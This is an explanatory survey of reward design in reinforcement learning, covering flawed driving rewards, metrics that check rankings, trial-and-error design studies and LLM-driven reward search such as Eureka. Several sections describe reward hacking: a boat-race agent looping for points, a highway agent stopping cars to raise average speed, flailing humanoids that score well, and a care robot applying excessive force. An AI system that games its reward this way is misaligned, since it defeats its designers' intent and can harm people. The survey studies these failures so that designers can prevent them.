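| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but earn or cost nothing | All 10 lacked at least one |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count given |
| 7. Trial and error | Rewards adjusted until one agent behaved well | All 8 teams that described their process |
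| 8. Incomplete description | No full account of the rewards, discount factor, end conditions and length of a time step | 9 of 10 papers |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to estimate both returns. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same paper, gives the calculations.

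The reward function published with CARLA, a driving simulator many researchers use, gives 1 point for each metre of progress. It subtracts 0.00002 points for complete damage to the car and 2 points for leaving the lane entirely. A successful one-kilometre drive returns 1,003, a drive that crashes halfway returns 501, and staying parked returns 0. In a highway-driving paper, the reward function subtracts 10 points for a collision. If the simulator runs at 30 steps a second, as Knox and colleagues assume, a car at top speed regains those points in a third of a second.

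These reward functions still rank a successful drive first, so a car that could drive perfectly would have no reason to crash. The fault matters when the car can't drive well, because a car that is certain to crash halfway would still earn more by setting off than by staying where it is. One of the seven failures comes from a racing game, though, and Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge it by the standards of real roads.

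Knox and colleagues accept that a strict collision penalty can teach an inexperienced agent never to move, which a designer might give as a reason for a lenient one. They suggest instead starting with a policy that already drives tolerably, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The reduced penalty is then a form of shaping that ends before training does. The true penalty describes the task, so it shouldn't depend on how well the agent currently drives.

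A designer can look for a loophole by taking a run that contains bad behaviour, editing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the two returns. If the original run has the higher return, there is probably a loophole. In the survey's mild case, a racing car kept to the middle of the track even where this was not the best line, because the rewards penalised distance from the middle. Knox and colleagues suspect they found nothing worse because trial and error had already removed the spectacular failures.

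To check for missing attributes, they listed eight things that a driving reward should cover: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside. Leaving one out amounts to being indifferent to it. They admit that judging whether a reward covers an attribute is subjective. For example, a penalty for acceleration captures some of the passengers' discomfort but not their fright when the car brakes late.

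A reward function can include the right attribute but measure it badly. Suppose it gives credit for the share of the route completed. One car always stops exactly halfway, while another completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both receive the same average reward, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that sometimes cancels than the one that always leaves them halfway to work. Finding this problem requires comparing policies, because no single trajectory reveals it.

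Redundant attributes cause a subtler error. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair bills, the reward function penalises a dented bumper twice. The designer has to separate the overlap and count it once rather than delete a term, because the collision term also covers injured people and the repair term also covers wear from careless driving.

### Turning weights into a crash rate

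Two of the nine reward functions correctly rank arriving above staying parked, and staying parked above crashing. For these two, Knox and colleagues also asked how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice under the reward function.

The method needs three trajectories: a safe default, a gamble that succeeds and the same gamble when it fails. If *p* is the chance of success, the designer looks for the value at which the gamble and the default have the same expected return:

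*G*_parked = *p* × *G*_success + (1 − *p*) × *G*_crash

which gives

*p* = (*G*_parked − *G*_crash) / (*G*_success − *G*_crash)

This *p* is the indifference point. If the car succeeds more often than that, driving earns more than staying parked.

Isele and colleagues (2018) trained a car to cross intersections with a reward of −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. A step lasts 0.2 seconds, and a run stops after 20 seconds. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes four seconds and covers about 20 metres. The returns are then:

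- parked: 100 × (−0.01) = −1
- success: 20 × (−0.01) + 1 = 0.8
- crash halfway: 10 × (−0.01) − 10 = −10.1

The indifference point is a (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835 probability of crossing without a crash. Under this reward function, driving therefore has the higher expected return even if the car crashes on almost one crossing in six.

To compare this with human drivers, Knox and colleagues convert it into distance per crash. For every crash there are 0.835 / 0.165, or about 5.06, successful crossings, plus the half-crossing that ended in the crash. Each crossing is 0.02 kilometres, so 5.56 crossings per crash means one crash every 0.11 kilometres.

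The time limit also affects the result. In the version of the task where buildings or other obstacles block the view, a run lasts up to 60 seconds, so staying parked returns −3. If the other returns stay the same, the indifference point falls to 0.65 and the accepted rate rises to one crash every 47 metres. A designer who lengthened the time limit so that the car could wait longer would also make riskier driving preferable to staying parked.

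Under the strictest of the nine reward functions, from the crowd-driving system LeTS-Drive, a crash every 1.02 kilometres is acceptable. Knox and colleagues estimate that a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes roughly once every 2,000 kilometres, or 2,000 times less often. They made this rough estimate by multiplying the crash rate for that age group by 37 to allow for the alcohol, but even a large error in it would not change the conclusion.

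The printed sum for LeTS-Drive also contains an error, because it omits the part of the collision penalty that grows with the square of the car's speed. It gives the crash a return of −515.71, which would lead to an indifference point of 0.82 and a crash every 0.2 kilometres. Including the missing part makes the return about −2,342, which gives the published indifference point of 0.96 and a crash every 1.02 kilometres.

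The same calculation can be run in reverse to find the penalty that a target crash rate requires. For a target of 100,000 kilometres per crash at the intersection, the collision penalty would have to be about 9 million, against a reward of 1 for getting across. Such a large penalty is hard to learn from, and standard software may clip it without warning. Clipping, which Knox lists among the hazards of reward design, cuts every reward to a fixed range, so a collision penalty of a million can end up the same size as the reward for arriving.

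In the preprint, Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the designer can add them up without choosing weights. Some prices already exist. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, and governments use such figures to weigh small reductions in the risk of death against their cost. Someone would still have to set a price for other outcomes, such as frightening a passenger.

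### Putting a number on the agreement

Comparing two orders by eye works for five trajectories but not for choosing among dozens of reward functions. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. They take every pair that a person has ranked and check how the reward function orders the same pair:

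coefficient = (*P* − *Q*) / √((*P* + *Q* + *X*₀)(*P* + *Q* + *Y*₀))

- *P*: pairs in the same order in both rankings
- *Q*: pairs in opposite orders
- *X*₀: pairs tied only under the reward function
- *Y*₀: pairs tied only in the person's ranking

The result is 1 when the rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. Statisticians know the formula as Kendall's tau-b.

In their example, a successful drive returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option, a car that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes, has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward function therefore ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather leave such a car parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

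The firefighter runs involve ties as well. Suppose an officer ranks them by proximity alone, going by how soon people got out. Early rescue comes first, then Suppress. Contain and Mixed tie for third place, and Rush is last because it leaves two people inside. The proximity totals agree with the officer on seven of the ten pairs. They put Mixed ahead of Suppress, which is the wrong way round. They tie Early rescue with Mixed where the officer doesn't, and they separate Contain from Mixed where the officer sees no difference. The coefficient is

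(7 − 1) / √(9 × 9) = 0.67

This is the same score as in the driving example, where the one mistake was sending out a car that crashes on a tenth of its trips. The coefficient counts all disagreements equally, regardless of severity, so a designer should still check which pairs were ranked incorrectly.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient, as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same state or the same mixture of states. If the starts differ, the potential at the start no longer cancels, and a suitable choice of potentials can reverse the ranking of any pair. Their proof covers runs that never end; for runs that do, the potential must also be zero at the end.

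A person doesn't need to rank every pair of trajectories, so a team could leave out pairs its members disagree about. The choice of trajectories matters more, because a set of similar ones doesn't test the reward function on the rest of the task. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using different kinds of trajectories, and they produced theirs by stopping agents at different stages of training.

They also tested how many trajectories are enough. Using 54 reward functions for a small grid game, they compared the coefficients from small samples with those from 1,200 trajectories. The average rank correlation was 0.83 with 12 trajectories and 0.93 with 25. Twelve trajectories can therefore separate good reward functions from bad ones, but can't reliably pick the better of two close candidates.

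### Eleven people and a hungry agent

The game, Hungry-Thirsty, takes place on a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent must eat to avoid hunger but can't eat while thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with a 10% chance at each step. Performance is measured by the number of steps, out of 200, that the agent is not hungry. A reward function for the game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

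Muslimani and colleagues recruited 11 people with reinforcement learning experience, showed them 12 trajectories ranked by a "domain expert", and repeatedly asked them which of two reward functions fitted the ranking better. Participants made these choices with the reward functions alone, with the coefficient added, and with both the coefficient and a plot of the two rankings. The researchers trained agents on every reward function to find the right answers.

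| Information shown | Better function chosen | Workload (1 to 7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 | 661 seconds |
| With the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 | 334 seconds |
| With the coefficient and plot | 95% | 1.83 | 393 seconds |

The improvements in accuracy and workload were statistically significant, but the time savings were not. The measured times also exclude ranking the trajectories, which someone would have to do in a real project. With the reward functions alone, 55% of participants did no better than guessing, although all of them had done research in the field and each function had only four numbers. Three participants made no mistakes even without help.

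Most of the choices were between a reward function that worked to some extent and one that hardly worked. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse function avoided hunger for fewer than two steps on average, while those trained on the better one avoided it for about 30 to 50. The participants also chose between finished functions instead of writing their own. Muslimani and colleagues plan to study how people write reward functions next.

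A more serious limitation is that no domain expert produced the ranking. The researchers generated it from the game's own performance measure, then used the same measure to decide which reward function was better. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps when the ranking is exactly right.

Muslimani and colleagues warn that a ranking that doesn't reflect what the person believes could mislead the whole design process. Suppose the officer in the firefighter example privately judges proximity by how soon people get out, but gives the ranking that would look best in an inquiry: Contain, Mixed, Suppress, Early rescue, Rush. The proximity totals now agree with the ranking on five pairs, disagree on four and tie on one, and the coefficient drops from 0.67 to 0.11. A designer who trusted that coefficient would change the scores to suit an opinion the officer doesn't hold.

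### Comparing two reward functions without training

Sometimes a designer has a trusted reward function and wants to know how far a new one departs from it, for example after simplifying it. Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed the EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) distance for this in 2021. Calculating it doesn't require training an agent. Each reward function is first converted to a standard form that removes any potential-based shaping, using averages over states and actions drawn at random. Both standard forms are then evaluated on the same large sample of steps to find their correlation ρ. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for two functions that differ only in shaping and positive scale, and 1 for exact opposites. But the random draws may combine states that could never follow one another in the task, and the result depends on which steps the designer samples. Muslimani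 and colleagues object that designers usually lack a trusted reward function, and therefore start from a person's ranking instead.

Trajectories can also be used for this comparison. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues drew 1,000 random pairs of firefighter runs and checked whether their learned rewards ordered each pair as the original rewards did, counting totals within 0.04 of each other as ties. Across six ways of weighting professionalism and proximity, the learned and original rewards agreed on 98.7% to 99.5% of pairs. If the original rewards followed the formula as printed, the learned rewards also reproduced its reversed sign.

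## Revising a reward function by trial and error

Designers usually find out what is wrong with a reward function by training an agent on it. They write a first version, train, watch what the agent does, edit a term or a weight, and train again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, reports a survey of 24 practitioners, 22 of whom had worked this way on their latest reward function. Eighteen had judged a version by watching the trained agent, and only two had scored example trajectories.

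Trial and error catches faults that nobody predicted, but an edit can also introduce a new one. The February 2026 firefighter rules penalised incapacitation but dropped the goal states. Under those rules, a firefighter with time to spare earned the most reward by walking up and down the stairs. A designer who edits after every disappointing run needs a fixed idea of what counts as an improvement.

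### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, supplied one. They separate the reward, which the agent learns from, from its fitness, which plays the part of the performance measure. In later notation, the best reward function is

*R*\* ∈ arg max E[*F*(*A*_M(*R*))]

Here *R* is a candidate reward function, *A*_M(*R*) is the policy that learning procedure *A* produces by training on *R* in environment *M*, and *F* is the performance measure. E is the average over randomness and, in the 2009 version, over a range of environments.

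Which reward function works best depends partly on the learning procedure. An ideal learner with unlimited time could train on the performance measure itself, provided that a reward function can express it. A real learner may score higher on that measure if it trains on a different reward function.

Singh and colleagues showed this with the original Hungry-Thirsty game, on a six-by-six grid where the agent lives for 75,000 steps. As in the later version, fitness counts only the steps on which the agent is fed. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each with the learning and exploration rates that suited it best. The best reward function gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't, so it penalised thirst, which fitness ignores. Every reward function that beat the best one that ignored thirst also penalised thirst. The penalty had to be small, and a difference of 0.04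 worked best. Some reward functions made drinking so attractive that the agent seldom ate.

In a second game, food came in boxes but appeared only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward function gave a small reward for opening boxes, so the agent had already learned to open them by the time food appeared.

Both results come from Q-learning agents. A reward function that makes up for one learner's weaknesses may do nothing for another.

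### Rewards tuned to one learner

Booth and colleagues measured how well reward functions carry over to other training settings and learning algorithms. In the Hungry-Thirsty game, with runs of 200 steps, they trained ten Q-learning agents on each of 5,196 reward functions. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate (how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates) and trained again. In a second experiment, they used 107 reward functions written by experts to compare Q-learning with PPO, DDQN and A2C, three algorithms that use neural networks.

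Each time, they ranked the reward functions by how many steps the agents stayed fed during training. The table shows how closely the rankings agree, measured by Kendall's tau-b, the statistic that the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is based on.

| Comparison | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
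| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

A reward function's high rank with one learner was therefore almost no help in predicting its rank with another. For example, one reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 2,000 practice runs, its agents were fed for about 94,000 steps with a discount factor of 0.8 but only about 13,000 with 0.99.

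The correlations probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. Changing the discount factor changes the task as well as the learner, so some reordering is expected. With ten agents per reward function, chance may also have affected the results. In the most extreme comparison of algorithms, one reward function averaged 232,055 fed steps with DDQN and 107 with A2C. When Booth and colleagues trained 30 more agents with each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, a gap that was still large but smaller by almost half.

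Tuning a reward function by trial and error can make comparisons between algorithms misleading. Suppose a team tunes a reward function with its own algorithm, then removes one component and sees performance fall. Performance may have fallen because the component is useful or because the team fitted the reward function to it.

For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 reward functions was the performance measure, which gives 1 for each step on which the agent is fed and 0 for every other step. The hints experts added did not improve on it.

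### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the Hungry-Thirsty game. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour, and those who trained the ten best agents received a bonus. The first 12 struggled on a six-by-six grid, so the other 18 used a four-by-four one.

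On average, each participant tried 4.1 reward functions. All but one added hints to their reward functions, although every available algorithm could learn from the performance measure alone.

The game's reward function consisted of four numbers and had to work with food and water in any two corners. When they were in adjacent corners, 83% of the final reward functions led an optimal agent to do as well as one that optimized the performance measure directly. When they were as far apart as possible, only 47% did, so the other 53% failed to express the task.

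Thinking aloud, 83% of participants described weighing how good each situation was. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and that being free of thirst was better than being free of hunger. The result was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Fed | −0.35 | 1 |

This reward function ranks individual moments reasonably, but the agent maximizes the sum of its rewards, so its best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever.

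A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps away and the agent eats for ten steps before it gets thirsty. A round trip earns 9 × 0.3 on the way out, 10 × 1 at the food and 9 × (−1) on the way back, a total of 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. An agent that stays at the water averages 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17 per step, even if it is thirsty a tenth of the time.

Only 30% of participants mentioned rewards accumulating. One of them warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water. But the reward function that Booth and colleagues report for this participant gives 0.5 for that state and fails when food and water are in opposite corners.

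Booth and colleagues also tested whether participants had fitted their reward functions to their own choice of algorithm. They trained standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C on every reward function each person had tried. Among the 22 people who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easy placements, 15 (68%) had discarded one that clearly beat their final choice with at least one algorithm. One person discarded a reward function with which DDQN agents stayed fed for about 28 steps per run, and submitted one with which they stayed fed for 0.2 steps.

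The 68% figure leans high because "clearly" meant a lead of only four fed steps in a 200-step run, and each person's discarded reward functions had about nine chances to reach that lead.

### Beginners with goals and rewards

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested how well volunteers, most of whom had never taken an AI course, could specify an agent's behaviour. The volunteers watched a video of a robot moving a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks or a self-driving car collecting a passenger, then specified that behaviour as both a goal and a reward function. For the goal, they ticked the facts that should be true at the end. For the reward function, they filled in a table of scores for taking each action while each fact was true. Other volunteers received a finished goal or reward function and picked the matching video out of three.

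| Task | People | Goals correct | Rewards correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specify the behaviour | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Specify, with videos that mark when a fact stops being true | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Specify, with scores for facts only (suitcase task) | 15 | 67% | 67% |
| Predict the behaviour | 15 | 93% | 91% |

Rani and colleagues had expected goals to be easier than reward tables. In the first test, many volunteers ticked facts that were true only along the way, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", even though the robot had put it down by the end. This mistake mattered less with reward tables, which can give points for picking the suitcase up. Once the videos showed when facts stopped being true, the two methods were about equal.

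The volunteers still preferred specifying goals. Specifying a reward function took them 149 seconds on average, compared with 82 for a goal, and they rated it as harder.

The beginners' and experts' figures are both 47%, but they come from very different tests. An expert's reward function had to work wherever the food and water were, while a beginner's only had to reproduce the behaviour in one video of a deterministic world. The beginner's also counted as correct even if other behaviour would have earned just as much reward. Still, the study suggests that people can read a small reward table without training, so a fire officer could usefully review one.

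### Asking questions instead of editing weights

Shi and Knox propose a procedure that would replace much of the guessing. The designer lists the objectives of a task and asks why each one matters until the answers stop changing. For example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both become "minimise time". The designer then chooses a measurement for each remaining objective and drops any that the others already cover.

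The designer then finds the weights by asking questions about whole trips. Suppose a passenger values an hour at somewhere between $0 and $64. The designer first asks whether they would pay $32 more for a trip that is an hour shorter. If they would, the designer asks about $48 next. Each answer halves the range, so six answers narrow it to a dollar. When the reward function has more terms, each question cuts the region of possible weights roughly in half, and the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of terms.

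People answering such questions compare outcomes, so they avoid the experts' mistake of rating single moments. Shi and Knox also guarantee that the answers never conflict, because no question repeats what earlier answers have settled. But this means that if the passenger gets the first question wrong, all later questions fall in the wrong half of the range, and nothing reveals the error. Repeating a few questions would take little effort and might expose it. So far, Shi and Knox have worked out only the process and its theory.

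### Handing the loop to a language model

Most recent work keeps the loop and gives the editing to a language model. The best-known early example is Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built on GPT-4. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, without any existing reward function, and writes 16 candidates.
2. A standard algorithm trains an agent on each one.
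3. The program keeps the candidate whose agent scores best on the performance measure.
4. It gives GPT-4 that candidate with a summary of how each reward term changed during training, and asks for 16 new versions.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each per task, which allowed up to 400 candidates. Eureka's reward functions beat those of the benchmarks' expert designers on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. The benchmark developers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings to make the human rewards work, which favoured the experts. But Eureka could select directly for the performance measure over hundreds of attempts.

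Eureka did better still when it started from a human-written reward function, even a poor one. Ma and colleagues suspect that designers usually know which quantities matter but are less skilled at combining them.

Many of the attempts were duplicates. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) gives an example from a simulated four-legged robot. Two candidate reward functions from the same round had the same logic but different wording, with "forward velocity reward" in one and "velocity reward" in the other.

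Selecting by score can also miss the behavior people prefer. Ma and colleagues had a person describe in words how a humanoid's running should improve, and passed the comments to GPT-4 in place of the automatic summary. The resulting agent ran a little slower than the best-scoring one but more steadily, and a large majority of 20 people who compared videos preferred it.

### Six methods under the same conditions

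Many variations on Eureka followed, each with its own tasks and training setup. In October 2026, researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic published *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which puts 14 methods into one program, including Eureka itself and a simplified form of the 2009 search by Singh and colleagues. They divide the loop into five stages:

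1. generating candidate reward functions
2. screening them before training, for example for coding errors or for ranking failed runs above successful ones
3. training a policy on each candidate that passes
4. evaluating the policies, by a benchmark score or by a model that looks at images of the behaviour
5. selecting which candidates to build on

One study compared six methods for revising reward functions on 21 simulated tasks. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search, and the sixth, CARD, trained four. REvolve, which evolves several separate populations of reward functions, did best in three of the four groups of tasks. None of the other five methods consistently beat another.

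Later rounds of revision helped less and less, probably because the language model mostly adjusted coefficients. The researchers also measured the EPIC distance between each round's best reward function and the reference reward, the hand-written one supplied with the benchmark. On ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, the distance fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. Being closer to the reference reward was not associated with higher scores either. The searches found reward functions that trained good policies but differed from the designers' own, as the 2009 definition allows.

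Next, they took 30 design choices from the literature and their own ideas and switched each one on in existing methods. Four clearly helped:

- judging the saved copy of the policy that earned the most under the candidate reward, instead of the last copy
- summarising the feedback to the language model
- scoring candidates by task success
- keeping the last four exchanges in the prompt

Advice on reward engineering, the simulator's code, and feedback on each reward term made no clear difference, although Ma and colleagues had found that Eureka's average score fell by 28.6% without the feedback. The two studies used different tasks and language models, so both results may be right, but a designer can't assume that a technique that helps in one setting will help in another.

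The researchers then built two recipes from simple choices. They started from *RDA*, which breaks a task into subtasks and has a vision-language model judge images of each policy, and tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks. The resulting recipe, ERA-U, makes five changes to RDA, such as asking for a short design plan before the code and replacing the current best reward function only when a new one beats it. ERA-S is identical except that it ranks candidates by the reference reward instead of the model's judgement. ERA-S came first overall and ERA-U second. The order stayed the same when the researchers left out every task they had used in development, so it did not depend on the recipes being tuned to those tasks.

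### High scores, strange behaviour

The researchers also checked whether the high-scoring policies did what a person would want. Two raters watched 257 video clips and scored all of them for completion (whether the agent did the task) and most for naturalness (whether it did the task the way the rater expected). Both raters co-wrote the paper, so the results are preliminary, though the worst cases take little expertise to judge.

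In HumanoidBench, a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl. Nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the robots flailed, and the raters judged all nine policies unnatural. To check that this wasn't an artifact of training, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned comparable reward. The reference reward for walking multiplies terms for posture, speed and low effort, none of which requires the robot to take steps.

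Assistax is a set of simulated care tasks. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force. This is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

| Tasks | Correlation of human completion ratings with benchmark score | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
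|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two low correlations have different causes. On HumanoidBench, the raters were stricter than the score because the score rewards upright forward movement even when it doesn't look like walking. On Assistax, they were more lenient because a video doesn't show whether the tool is touching the patient or how hard it presses. Watching the agent, as most practitioners do, would therefore reveal that a humanoid is flailing but could miss that a robot is pressing hard enough to crush a patient's arm.

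A vision-language model has the same difficulty and others too. On policies with high benchmark scores, the model's completion ratings were off by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. A search that relies on such a model's ratings gets its least reliable feedback when comparing good policies.

Only 11 of the 75 clips that the raters considered largely complete looked clearly unnatural. The raters agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83), so adding naturalness to the performance measure would require deciding whose expectations to use.

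### What to hold fixed while revising

Many of these failures come from letting the test change along with the reward function, or from testing under a single set of conditions.

**The performance measure.** Booth and colleagues advise defining two rewards, one to state the task and one to help the agent learn. The designer can then edit the learning reward as often as necessary and judge every version by the task reward. On the humanoid and care tasks, most of the automated methods used the hand-written reference reward as the performance measure, so its faults affected how they ranked candidates. A second measure that the search doesn't use can reveal such faults. Assistax has a separate score for patients' preferences, and the policy that pressed too hard did badly on it. If the performance measure turns out to be wrong, the designer should correct it openly and score the earlier versions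 again.

The October 2026 comparison used one learning algorithm for each group of tasks. This made the comparison fair, but it didn't test whether the winning reward functions would work with other algorithms. Before settling on a reward function, a designer should train agents on the best few candidates with at least two algorithms and several random seeds. If a candidate works with only one algorithm, it may still be useful for training that agent, but other teams shouldn't adopt it as a statement of the task.

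How well a reward function works can depend on the situation. The experts' success rate, for example, fell from 83% to 47% when the food and water were moved further apart. A designer revising the firefighter scores could work from the default fire and set aside others, such as a severe fire with one person inside, for a final test. If the designer then edits the scores in response to the results, the final test needs new fires.

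These checks take fewer training runs than the search itself. Training three finalists with two algorithms, five times each, takes 30 runs, while one automated search in the October comparison usually took 40.

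## When the written reward misses something

A reward function can pass every test its designer runs and still leave out something important. How much harm the omission does depends on which behaviors the agent can find. The parcel robot's reward function has no term for breakage, and the ramp route gives an undiscounted return of 6. A robot too weak to throw the parcel from the ramp onto the desk takes this route and delivers the vase inside intact. With a stronger arm, it could throw the parcel and skip the step to the landing, which would raise the return to −3 + 10 = 7 but break the vase.

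The omission is as easy to miss when an agent has had little training as when its arm is weak. An agent may never try throwing during brief training, but probably will if it trains for longer. Good behaviour from one agent is therefore poor evidence about how the reward function will work for a better one.

The best-known example is a boat race that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI described in 2016. The agent was supposed to win, but its reward was the game's points, and it learned to loop in one place collecting them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that winning and scoring points can go together in every situation the designer has seen, until an agent reaches one where it can score points without winning.

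### Nine flawed rewards, larger and larger agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how such failures depend on the agent's ability. They used four simulated tasks: controlling cars on a highway, setting social distancing rules in a pandemic, dosing insulin, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each task they trained agents on a flawed reward and judged them by a "true" one. The nine flawed rewards contained three kinds of error:

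- **Misweighting:** the reward has the right quantities but the wrong weights, such as too small a penalty for changing lanes.
- **Ontological error:** the reward uses a different quantity for the same idea, such as average speed instead of commuting time.
- **Wrong scope:** the reward measures the quantity in too small an area, such as speed only near a junction.

They then increased the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the task.

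| Kind of error | Flawed rewards | True reward fell in larger agents | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ontological | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Wrong weights did less harm than wrong or missing quantities, although nine hand-picked cases are too few to establish a rule. Model size is also only one source of an agent's ability, and training time is another. In Riverraid, a misweighted reward that looked harmless in this comparison did harm when Pan and colleagues trained the agent for longer. The true reward rose at first and then fell, while the flawed reward kept rising.

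In one highway task, cars on a slip road have to merge into traffic, and the agent controls some of them. The true reward favours short commutes, but the agent trains on average speed. Small networks learned to merge, slowing the other cars slightly. Networks above a certain size instead stopped their cars on the slip road, so the far more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down.

To see why stopping earns a higher reward, suppose twenty cars each have a kilometre to drive. If the last one merges, everyone drives at 25 metres per second and each trip takes 40 seconds. If it stops, the other nineteen drive at 30, and the average speed across all twenty rises to 28.5. But if the stopped car waits ten minutes before driving its kilometre, the average trip takes about 63 seconds. The smaller networks showed no sign of this policy, so a designer extrapolating from them would have expected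 a slightly better merge.

Two of the five failures are more debatable. In the pandemic task, the larger agent imposed restrictions before hospitals showed signs of strain, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because early restrictions may be unpopular and the true reward includes political cost. In the insulin task, the larger agent reduced the patient's risk but used more insulin, and the true reward was the cost of treatment. At their prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit is worth about 4,200 extra units. Many patients would pay more than that to avoid the emergency. Both agents optimized the written reward, but whether the results were worse depends on accepting the researchers' choice of true reward.

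In most cases, the flawed rewards had a strong positive correlation with the true reward across 30 sample runs, even when the agent was exploiting them. The correlation was higher for agents at the start of training than at the end. Checking a reward function by ranking trajectories can therefore miss a flaw if all the trajectories come from weak agents. The written reward and the true reward may rank those trajectories similarly but disagree as the agents improve.

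Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller agent that a person had approved. They measured how often a detector scored a bad policy higher than an acceptable one, where guessing gives 50%. No detector worked well on every task. One reached 88.9% on a highway bottleneck but only 45.2% on the pandemic task, and another reached 88.1% on the pandemic task but 57.1% on one version of the merging task.

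### When a simpler reward is safe

Designers leave things out partly because a complete reward function would be too long to write. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when an incomplete one is guaranteed to be safe. Let *J*₁ and *J*₂ be a policy's expected returns under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, for a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

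*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

The written and true rewards are an unhackable pair if switching from one policy in the set to another never raises the return under one reward while lowering it under the other. Ties are allowed, so two policies may have equal returns under the written reward but different returns under the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen.

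| True value of each room | Written reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Hackable: the attic alone beats the bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Hackable: the attic and bedroom beat the kitchen |

In the first row, a designer can safely omit the kitchen, but not both the kitchen and the bedroom. Ignoring the differences between rooms is safe until the kitchen is worth more than the other two together. The designer would need to know the true values quite well to tell these cases apart.

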